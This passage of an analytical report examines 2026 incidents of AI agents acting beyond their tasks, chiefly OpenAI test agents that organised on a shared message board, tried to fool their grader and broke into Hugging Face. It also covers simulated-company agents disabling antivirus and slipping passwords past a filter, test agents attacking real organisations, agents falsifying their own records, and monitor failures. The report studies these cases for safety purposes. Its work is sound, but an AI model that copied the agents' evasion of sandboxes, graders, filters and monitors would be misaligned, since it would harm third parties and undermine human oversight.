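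The report has some support from a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, who also linked botched patches to the NSA and bank outages (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). The NSA, however, publicly attributed its outage to "scheduled routine maintenance".

These explanations may all be true, since installing patches is routine maintenance, a patch is a software release, and a faulty patch contains a bug. The patching explanation for these two failures is plausible but unproven, because neither JPMorgan nor the NSA has publicly identified the patch or the flaw it was meant to fix. Without that information, an outsider cannot tell a rushed security fix from an ordinary faulty release.

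A rush of patches in November doesn't explain the two largest failures. Microsoft introduced its defect in July, and the FAA's contractor was replacing an ageing telephone-company line, not closing a security flaw. The title of *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) implies that AI caused the outages, but the article describes people installing fixes for flaws that AI had found.

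### The PHP flaws and the rush to patch

The discovery of two flaws in PHP the month before had shown why organisations were in such a hurry. PHP is a programming language that helps run about 70% of the world's websites, and the flaws could let an outsider take over a server. Researchers found them in August 2026 using OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Richter (2026) in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP*. The security company Wiz found them with models from OpenAI and Google, and another company, Calif, found them separately in an audit that OpenAI paid for (Yeni Şafak, *AI exposes critical PHP flaws, sparking global website shutdowns*). Wiz said that at least one of the flaws affected every version of PHP from the past decade (Krebs, *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, 2026).

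The researchers kept the flaws secret while PHP's developers prepared a fix, but Amazon's security staff recorded an attempt to use them on 17 October, four days before the announcement. Richter calls this a leak, whereas Amazon said it was unclear how the attacker had learned of the flaws. A leak is fairly likely, but the attacker might also have found these old flaws with AI, as two groups of researchers had.

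PHP released the fix on 21 October. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and eventually millions. An operator who spent a week testing the patch before installing it would have been exposed to these attacks.

The NSA told organisations to install the fix immediately or disconnect the affected systems. Government websites in Australia, Finland and the Netherlands went offline, along with some belonging to insurers and transport operators, according to The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (2026). Most of these shutdowns were precautions and do not show that attackers had got in. On the first day, the security company watchTowr had seen many attempts to break in but none that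 succeeded, according to Greig's *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (2026).

The PHP case is good evidence for the first part of the indirect route from AI to outages, in which AI finds a serious flaw and operators have to act at once. It is weaker evidence for the last part, in which a hurried patch breaks the system it was meant to protect, because website owners in October mostly chose to go offline. The banks and the NSA, if the private accounts are right, brought their systems down by mistake.

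The large number of patches makes such mistakes more likely. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Suppose that each fix has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something important, independently of the others. With 170 fixes, the chance of at least one breakage is about 16%. With 1,400, it is about 75%, even if engineers test every fix as carefully as before. The failure rate is invented, and no organisation uses every product that Microsoft fixes, but installing more fixes still raises the chance of a breakage. The risk rises further if engineers also spend less time on each test.

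Bank of America had 3,000 employees working on flaws Anthropic's model Mythos had exposed, and hired 1,000 contractors to help. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person who approves a patch sees the recommendation but not the systems the patch affects. Someone who can't see those systems is as weak a safeguard as a tired supervisor who approves everything.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, compares the disruption to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is annoying but better than a collapse. He expects the number of discoveries to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, expects more capable models to keep finding flaws. The Cato Institute argues that AI probably prevented worse outages and that strict regulation could deprive defenders of the tools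 they need.

The bridge comparison is persuasive for PHP, where attacks had already begun. It is weaker for flaws that no attacker is known to be using, because an operator may have time to test the fix properly. Limits on autonomous agents would do little to prevent this kind of harm, because the models found the flaws while working for security researchers, and people decided when to install the patches.

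### Was the week unusual?

Rob Karas, an official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, had his team compare that week's network outages with those of the previous 52 weeks. He said at a conference that outages were "up a little bit", but not enough to make a big difference (MeriTalk, 2026).

Karas's comparison counts against a sudden wave of failures with a common cause. It doesn't show that the week was ordinary, since a simple count gives a small company's network the same weight as Microsoft's email, and Karas himself called the ground stop and the Microsoft outage "big events". The comparison also counts against the patching theory, because if hurried patches were breaking systems everywhere, the number of outages should have risen noticeably. A defender of the theory could reply that the rush had been going on for months, so the earlier weeks already included its effects. Testing that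 would require outage counts going back to before AI began finding so many flaws, and a record of which outages followed a patch.

### CrowdStrike, an accident without an agent

Large accidental outages also happened before companies used many agents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update made CrowdStrike's program try to read a 21st item in a list of 20, which crashed the computers. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines went down, including some at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not download a repair, so technicians had to fix them by hand.

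This is the closest real example of the thousand pumping stations that share one flaw. The computers belonged to unrelated organisations and had only the program and its update in common. A utility whose agents all use one model takes a similar risk whenever the supplier changes that model.

Updating a few machines first and waiting before updating the rest would have caught CrowdStrike's error within minutes, because the computers crashed almost at once, but it would have missed Microsoft's defect, which sat on working servers for more than three months until the load rose. A flaw in an agent could likewise appear immediately or only under heavier load. Yue's agent behaved well in a small inbox and failed in a large one, so a trial on a few quiet pumping stations might not show how the same agents would behave in a storm.

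## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of a large agent cluster doing wrong without a person telling it to. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together, whereas Lemkin's and Yue's agents each went wrong alone. Many of the Hugging Face agents wrote that the attack was outside their task.

Three accounts describe the attack. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written jointly by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, came out the same day.

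### A test that many agents could not pass

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack, so that it could choose safeguards before releasing them. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, some for several days. Each had its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact the other agents, but all could install software from the same internal store.

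OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure what the models could do without them. About 95% of the agents that METR linked to the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest of the agents linked to the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers were already using with the filters on.

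Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. A program can have a real flaw that gives an attacker no way to reach the flag, and this is hard to tell in advance. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs have this problem. OpenAI counts 198 tasks, or 22%, that no model has solved in its tests, though some of these may only be very hard. The unsolved tasks caused most of the trouble, since they made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. An agent that can do its task has little reason to look for a way around it, but these agents were persistent, had days to work and could not succeed by following the rules.

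### Two months of warnings

The agents had been contacting one another since May. On 12 May, in a training run, an agent could not reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a note in the shared software store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found such notes and started adding their own. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet without permission. Around then, an internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access.

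On 27 June a monitoring tool warned OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later the agents' traffic brought the store down. Agents had also taken administrator control of the store, and staff discovered the takeover when they investigated the outage. OpenAI rebuilt the store on 6 July, which erased the agents' notes, and restarted the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered.

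Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. That is fair, and it means that calling the agents unsupervised is only partly accurate. People saw an early version of the behaviour two weeks before the attack and let it continue, although they had the power to stop it. OpenAI's repair fixed a flaw in the store, but this dealt with only part of the problem, because the models had learned during training to use whatever channel they could find. They had a new message board within a day of the restart.

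### How the agents organised themselves

On the evening of 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a note on a message board to ask for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so any of them could have submitted the right answer. METR writes that they could have got a perfect score by doing so. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred from it that a grader would examine the record of their work and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. OpenAI was not using such a grader, but the agents spent days trying to fool one, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

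About ten hours after the first note, a new agent joined the board. It had the same task as the agent that started the board and a much larger computing budget, so the older agent sent it a file of findings and let it take over the research. The new agent divided the work into projects and sent other agents hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those issued on the board while it was active. METR followed 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with the new agent, sometimes through other agents that had passed on parts of their own assignments.

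Nobody had put the agent in charge. It plausibly became the leader because it arrived early with a plan and a large budget, and because training had rewarded the other agents for cooperating. OpenAI had taught its models to assign tasks and share results through an official tool, and it thinks they carried the habit over to improvised channels.

The agents also developed rules. They recorded who "owned" a piece of work and posted HOLD or VETO to stop others from interfering with it. In one case an agent wanted to replace a missing file whose owner had gone silent. It looked for a precedent, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. The owner later thanked it. Other agents followed the rules only in form. One proposed a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and took the silence as consent. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's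 name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check the sender.

Some agents that were running out of budget agreed to help the group by running experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, and other agents pressured them to go through with it. One message told a volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". In an early experiment, the volunteer permanently stopped responding, and the other agents warned everyone not to repeat it. An agent working alone could not have learned to avoid the experiment, because trying it would have ended its run. Some agents also falsified parts of the records of their own actions. METR found such cases in about 7% of the records, and all of them were small tests.

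The cluster never found a general way to fool the grader, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. But the cluster could pursue many ideas at once, and one agent's discovery was soon available to hundreds of others.

### Three days inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts datasets of earlier attempts at tests like ExploitGym, and the agents looked there for clues about the grader. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face user logins exposed on the public internet and shared them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent used a malicious dataset to extract internal information from one of Hugging Face's servers, including credentials for the company's live systems. Another agent repeated this and posted the method, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in.

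At around 16:00 UTC on 11 July, an agent first ran its own commands on one of Hugging Face's systems. By that afternoon, about 700 agents were taking part, and about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least a few hours joined the attack. Coordinators gave agents "lanes" to work in. The agents had administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers less than 13 hours after the first command.

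At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents ended their runs at the same time, including the last of the eleven that the analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably shut them down. The remaining agents kept taking data until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its staff then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial models, but safety filters blocked their requests because the filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

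When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it wrote that "an autonomous AI agent system" had carried it out but that it did not know which model was involved. OpenAI did not know either, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents attacking its internal systems. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI discovered it was responsible. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

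Hugging Face, a technology company with its own AI-based defences, had therefore shut the agents out six days before the alert that led OpenAI to them. A small water company might not have noticed the intruders, and OpenAI was not yet looking for them.

### What the agents reached and what they left alone

The agents ran commands on 41 of the production systems that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They downloaded four private collections of the company's source code and gathered credentials for its private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also altered a private code collection and proposed a change to the company's software that never took effect. OpenAI (2026) added in an update to its first announcement that the agents had used four accounts on other online services, two of them only to read information.

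The agents did little damage relative to the access they gained. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, and it checked that the software it distributes was clean. According to the company's later technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected systems, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, but neither its account nor OpenAI's describes an outage.

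Of the five stages from intrusion to physical harm, the agents completed entry and movement through an office-type network. They never reached operational technology (OT), so the incident cannot show whether they could have changed a physical process.

The agents could have done more damage at Hugging Face than they did. One agent noticed that a key it held could restart or delete running servers. It reasoned that doing so was not part of its task and posed serious ethical risks, so it left the servers alone while continuing with the intrusion. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is reassuring about that agent's behaviour but not about security, since the servers kept running because the agent chose to leave them alone. Deleting them would not have helped any agent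 to pass ExploitGym, and an agent whose task would go better with the servers off might not hold back.

### Why they attacked and why so few refused

No person intended the harm. OpenAI had authorised attacks only on the test programs, so the very large-scale intrusion was unauthorised.

The two reports disagree somewhat about what the agents were looking for. OpenAI describes them as trying to steal solutions to the tasks, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. METR had an AI model read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list the reasons that appeared in each agent's reasoning, the text a model writes as it works out what to do. An agent could have more than one reason.

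| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| Finding a way to reset the test program | 25 |
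| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the grader for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check its choices closely, and the agents' written reasoning may not fully reflect their motives. METR's interpretation still fits the other evidence better, because the agents already had the flags and many had concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution. The difference matters for prevention because keeping solutions off the internet might deter agents looking for answers to copy, but would not deter agents trying to study their grader.

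Many agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another acknowledged the same thing but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent came across another agent's malicious datasets, described them as malicious activity, and decided to stay away.

More often, ethical objections changed how the agents attacked without stopping the attack. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and invited the others to object. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person into giving something away. This was apparently the same agent that had found the Hugging Face logins and taken the first data from the company's servers.

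None of the agents told a human. In about 1,300 records, METR found between three and six agents that considered it. Some wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it, and some reported to the message board, which they treated as the proper authority. Utilities could give every agent a simple way to alert a person, but agents might not use it, since the ones in this case never looked for one.

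OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to training. A model in training receives a reward when it completes a task, and it may get the same reward for cheating. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software, obtained the original, copied it and earned the reward. In one of the training runs behind the experimental model, agents became more likely over time to probe systems they were not supposed to touch. If cheating had often worked before, it is less surprising that hundreds of copies of the model tried it again.

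One refusal made no difference partly because so many of the agents were copies. They mostly ran on one model and tended to reach the same decision, which is a correlated failure of judgement. Among seven hundred people recruited for a burglary, several would probably have called the police. Hammond and colleagues warned that agents could collude with their monitors, and this collusion is likely to be worse when both are copies of one model.

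### Could people have read the messages?

If OpenAI had known about the board, it could easily have afforded to pay people to read everything on it. At 30 seconds per item, reading the 70,000 messages and files would take about 583 hours. Over the five days the board was active, that would require roughly 15 people working eight-hour shifts, with about five reading at any time.

The real task would have been much harder. The messages were full of abbreviations, and even the investigators found them hard to understand without a lot of context. About 6,000 of the items were files, which take longer than 30 seconds to read. The items also arrived unevenly, peaking on 11 July, when a quick response mattered most.

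The board also showed only what the agents told each other. To see what they did, someone would have to read about 1,300 records. Many ran to millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Suppose each had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words. At 250 words a minute, one record would take 50 hours to read and all of them 65,000 hours, which is five days' work for about 1,600 people. This counts only the agents that used the board. Tens of thousands were running, and nobody could have known beforehand whose records to read.

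A supervisor can see that something is wrong by reading a small sample of the board. On the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the items concerned the attack, so a random sample of ten would have had a 99.99% chance (1 − 0.4¹⁰) of including at least one of them. By then the agents were already inside Hugging Face, but cheating had dominated the board since 10 July, so a small sample could have revealed it a day earlier.

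Nobody was checking the board, and the staff who had found an earlier board in June had let the run continue. These were bigger problems than the number of readers. Human supervision depends on someone who knows where to look, understands what they see, and is expected to stop the agents when in doubt.

OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. If the monitor raises a serious alarm and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI claims this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but the claim is made with hindsight, and METR's investigation did not cover the company's remedies.

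### Limits of the investigation

The independent evidence comes from three people, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days in total at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions to investigate. The investigation did not cover the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or the earlier training. The evidence about what the agents took therefore comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face, which both have reasons to play it down.

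OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also admits knowing, while writing, that its report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It says this influenced some of its editing but that it stands by its findings.

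The records were incomplete. They covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board, and the agents sometimes communicated elsewhere. The investigators could not question the experimental model, which OpenAI had locked away.

A more serious weakness is that AI agents did most of the reading. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It overlooked data, invented differences between two sets of records and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face under a misleading description. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but could not rule them out.

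These problems affect the figures on motives more than the message count or the order of events. The figures on motives depend much more on a model's judgement of another model's reasoning. The message count and the order of events are based largely on stored messages, and the companies' own logs support the main dates.

### A loosened test or a warning about deployed clusters?

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required several unusual conditions at once. The agents had instructions to hack, the filters that would normally have restrained them were off, many of their tasks were impossible, and some had far larger budgets than customers get. Most ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to sell. A cluster of agents that schedules maintenance for a water company would differ in nearly all these respects.

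OpenAI has some evidence for this reading. When it repeated ExploitGym with the software and instructions that its customers' agents use, the agents' tendency to attack outside systems fell by as much as a hundredfold. These experiments are preliminary, and OpenAI ran them itself. But the investigators also thought the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

However, loosened safeguards only partly explain the attack. OpenAI turned off protections against hacking in general, but it never told the agents that they could ignore the limits of their task. They understood those limits and crossed them anyway. The earlier incidents in May also did not involve a hacking test. The agent that left the first note needed a protein file, and another agent that needed the same file used an exposed Hugging Face login to search for it. Deployed agents will also encounter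 missing files and impossible tasks. The May agents were in training and lacked some of the safeguards that customers' agents have, so the incidents do not show how a deployed cluster would behave, but they do show that this kind of behavior can begin in ordinary work.

A hundredfold reduction is also harder to interpret for a cluster than for a single agent. It would cut the 700 attackers to seven. With only seven, the attack might never have grown, since many of the 700 joined when it was already under way. But a single agent found the logins and made the first intrusion, and the others copied it. Finding out which effect is stronger would require testing whole clusters with the normal safeguards on, including on some impossible tasks.

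The case is therefore strong evidence that capable agents can find one another, divide up work and break into a real company without being told to, but weak evidence about how often deployed agents would do so. It also bears on the claim that safeguards will contain a failure when no person is watching. The agents got out of OpenAI's sandboxes even though the sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, a separation similar to the one NIST recommends between a plant's OT and its office network. OpenAI now plans to use several independent barriers, on the assumption that agents may get through any one of them, and a utility that puts agents near its control systems should assume the same.

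## Other agents that broke into systems without being told to

The attack on Hugging Face came out of one unusual test, so it is a poor guide to how common unauthorised action is. Other evidence from 2026 is more varied. Researchers saw agents break rules while doing office work in a simulated company, and Anthropic and a British government institute each found that agents being tested had targeted strangers' computers. METR has also collected 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions. These cases leave little doubt that the behaviour extends beyond one company's models, but they are much less useful for estimating how often it happens.

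### Office work in a simulated company

The experiment closest to ordinary business use is Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (March 2026). Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI models, simulated the network of an invented firm, MegaCorp, and gave agents three routine jobs there. The agents ran on standard models from leading developers. Irregular described the job to each agent and pressed it to finish, using wording the company considers common practice. For example, it told agents that the task was urgent, or that they should analyse any error and find a way to proceed. The instructions did not mention security or hacking.

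In one research job, a lead agent sent a subagent to fetch a document from the company's internal wiki, but the wiki denied access. The lead agent kept demanding another way until the subagent found a weakness in the wiki's code, posed as an administrator and took the document. Another agent, which managed backups, had to download a file that was actually malware. When the antivirus software blocked the file, the agent found an administrator's password, used it to turn the software off, and finished the download.

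In the third job, one agent wrote social media posts and another reviewed them. A malicious user asked for a post that contained passwords. The reviewing agent refused at first but gave in after the writing agent argued that management had approved the post and that failure would cost the company money. A filter then blocked the post, so the agents disguised the password until the filter missed it.

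The wiki case is a clear example of unauthorised action, since the user made an innocent request and the agents chose to break in. The social media case is closer to misuse because the user wanted the passwords out, although the agents worked out how to get them past the filter. Both cases show how a second agent can contribute to a breach. An agent working alone might have reported that it had no access to the document. At MegaCorp, the report went to another agent, which had instructions to persist and sent the first agent back. In the social media case, the reviewing agent was meant to be a safeguard, but the other agent persuaded it not to act as one.

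Irregular writes that agents behaved this way in "a meaningful fraction of runs", which could mean a tenth or a half. It names four contributing factors: freedom to run any command, instructions that encourage persistence, obstacles such as being denied access, and agents pushing one another. A utility could easily test the effect of the instructions by running the same job with and without the wording that encourages persistence.

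Agents may also attack one another. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic put three groups of Claude agents on one virtual machine and told them to convert a system into different programming languages. The groups came into conflict over space on the machine and began attacking each other. Hammond and colleagues warned about this kind of conflict.

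### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when people deliberately try to cause trouble, whereas most of the trouble at MegaCorp started with an innocent request. Six agents ran for two weeks while twenty invited AI researchers tried to make them misbehave. The agents used OpenClaw, the program that deleted Summer Yue's emails. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a model that anyone can download, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, a lasting memory and access to a chat server. They could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. Every agent had an owner, but many of the researchers contacted the agents as strangers.

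The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. In one, a researcher told an agent called Ash a fictional password, asked it to keep the password secret, and then asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it offered to reset its whole email setup. The researcher approved, and confirmed when Ash asked again. The reset cut Ash off from its mail, and its owner had to reinstall the software by hand. Ash claimed to have deleted the secret, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's server.

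Another researcher invented an urgent problem and got Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. A different agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a social security number but sent it, along with bank and medical details, when asked for the whole email that contained it. The agents did refuse some requests, including one to help fake the sender of an email.

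These breaches are better evidence about hijacking than about unauthorised action, since a person was pushing the agents at nearly every step. OpenClaw let the agents schedule work for themselves, but they almost always asked their owners for detailed instructions instead, even when told to act on their own. The scheduling software was faulty for part of the study, which may partly explain this, but the agents behaved the same way after it was repaired.

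Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, which requires only one example, and did not try to estimate how often they do. They also used an early version of a program and gave it very broad permissions. Authentication would probably have prevented many of these breaches, because the agents' main mistake was obeying people who were not their owners.

### Real organisations, mistaken for targets

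OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own hacking tests for agents that had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents among 141,006 runs. In August the company found test records that this search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, which Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a longer assessment.

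Irregular built the tests in all four cases. Each agent had to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional company's network. The agent was told it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The instructions set no limits on where the agent could look.

The table also includes the tests in *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. All five rows describe hacking tests run with the filters that customers' agents have turned off.

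| Date in 2026 | Tester and model | Real target | Harm | When found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | A third party's computer | Agent took passwords, saw one person's details and changed settings | About seven months later |
| April to July | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional one | Agents took user data and deleted records | 24 July |
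| April to July | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | 15 computers, then a security company's systems | Malicious code ran and the agent stole credentials | 24 July |
| April to July | Anthropic, internal research model | One company's web application | Agent broke in, then stopped | 24 July |
| 25–28 July | AISI, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | An open-source project and its maintainers, among others | None that AISI could find | 28 July |

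The two organisations that Anthropic reached first had not noticed the intrusions, whereas Hugging Face had locked its intruders out within three days.

The January incident began when the agent accidentally broke its own target, which made the task impossible. It then tried eight times to leave the test. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* (2026), it could not get out, so it looked for another way to finish and attacked a stranger's machine. OpenAI's agents had also faced impossible tasks. Giving agents a working way to quit would take developers almost no effort, and it would probably have prevented the January attack.

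The Mythos 5 agent made the most elaborate effort. It planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public software repository, expecting the fictional company to install it. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to buy a number but could not find the money, so it found an email service that did not require one. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware, and the agent used credentials from that computer to get further into the company's systems.

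Early in the run, the agent wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because its computers showed the year as 2026.

### Were the agents deceived?

In July, Anthropic said these incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure. The agents acted on false information about where they were. If that fully explains the incidents, the remedy is to disconnect the test properly and describe it honestly to the agents.

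Anthropic has since changed its mind, and writes that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said. When its researchers showed Mythos 5 the same computer output without the rest of the record, the model was much more likely to recognise a real system. When they restarted the run from various points and made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

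The later explanation is more convincing because it rests on experiments, but it also implies that the problem is harder to fix. Honest instructions still help with some models. The Opus 4.7 agents recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, these agents went ahead much less often. Stating an agent's limits explicitly is therefore worthwhile for a utility, but not a sufficient safeguard on its own.

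The internal research model stopped by itself once it identified its target as real, which made it seem the most encouraging case. But it continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns, so the first result may have been luck.

An agent's biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor, even when the two are not colluding. Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on the records of the three July incidents. The one that reads a model's written reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that the computers were simulated. Another, which blocks harmful actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably.

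### A rate from 122 runs

Unusually, AISI's report gives both the number of runs in which agents misbehaved and the total number of runs. Seven models attempted a hacking challenge 122 times between them. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope that affected or targeted real people and organisations.

Most of the actions were part of one effort by Mythos 5. An agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI admits that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on an attentive person rather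 than a technical barrier.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed share, n the number of runs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives a range from about 4.5% to 14.4%. The average hides large differences between models, however.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share | 95% interval |
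|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The headline figure of 8.2% depends partly on which models AISI tested. It would have been more than twice as high if AISI had tested only Mythos 5.

The intervals are also too narrow, because the formula assumes that the runs were independent and they were not. The agents were taking separate tests, but one left messages on a public website that offered to work with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and followed them, so some of the agents had begun to act like a cluster. Some of the ten runs might therefore have been harmless if an earlier one had been. If the 122 runs contained only as much information as 30 independent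 ones, the interval would be about 3% to 23%.

None of this shows how often agents in ordinary use would leave the area they are permitted to work in. These agents had been told to hack something, unlike a company's maintenance agent. The filters, which might have blocked many of the actions, were off. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could succeed only by leaving the permitted area. AISI doubts that this explains every case, because some agents left the area even though they had what they needed to solve the task within it.

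These rates depend heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic's first search found six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, while AISI's figure is about 1 in 12. The rates differ by a factor of about 1,900, even though Mythos 5 took part in both sets of tests. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude might have reached the internet, and most of those agents may never have had a connection, whereas all of AISI's agents had one.

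Newer models may behave better. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and its successors Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The successors always wrote first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world.

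### Ordinary use and METR's count

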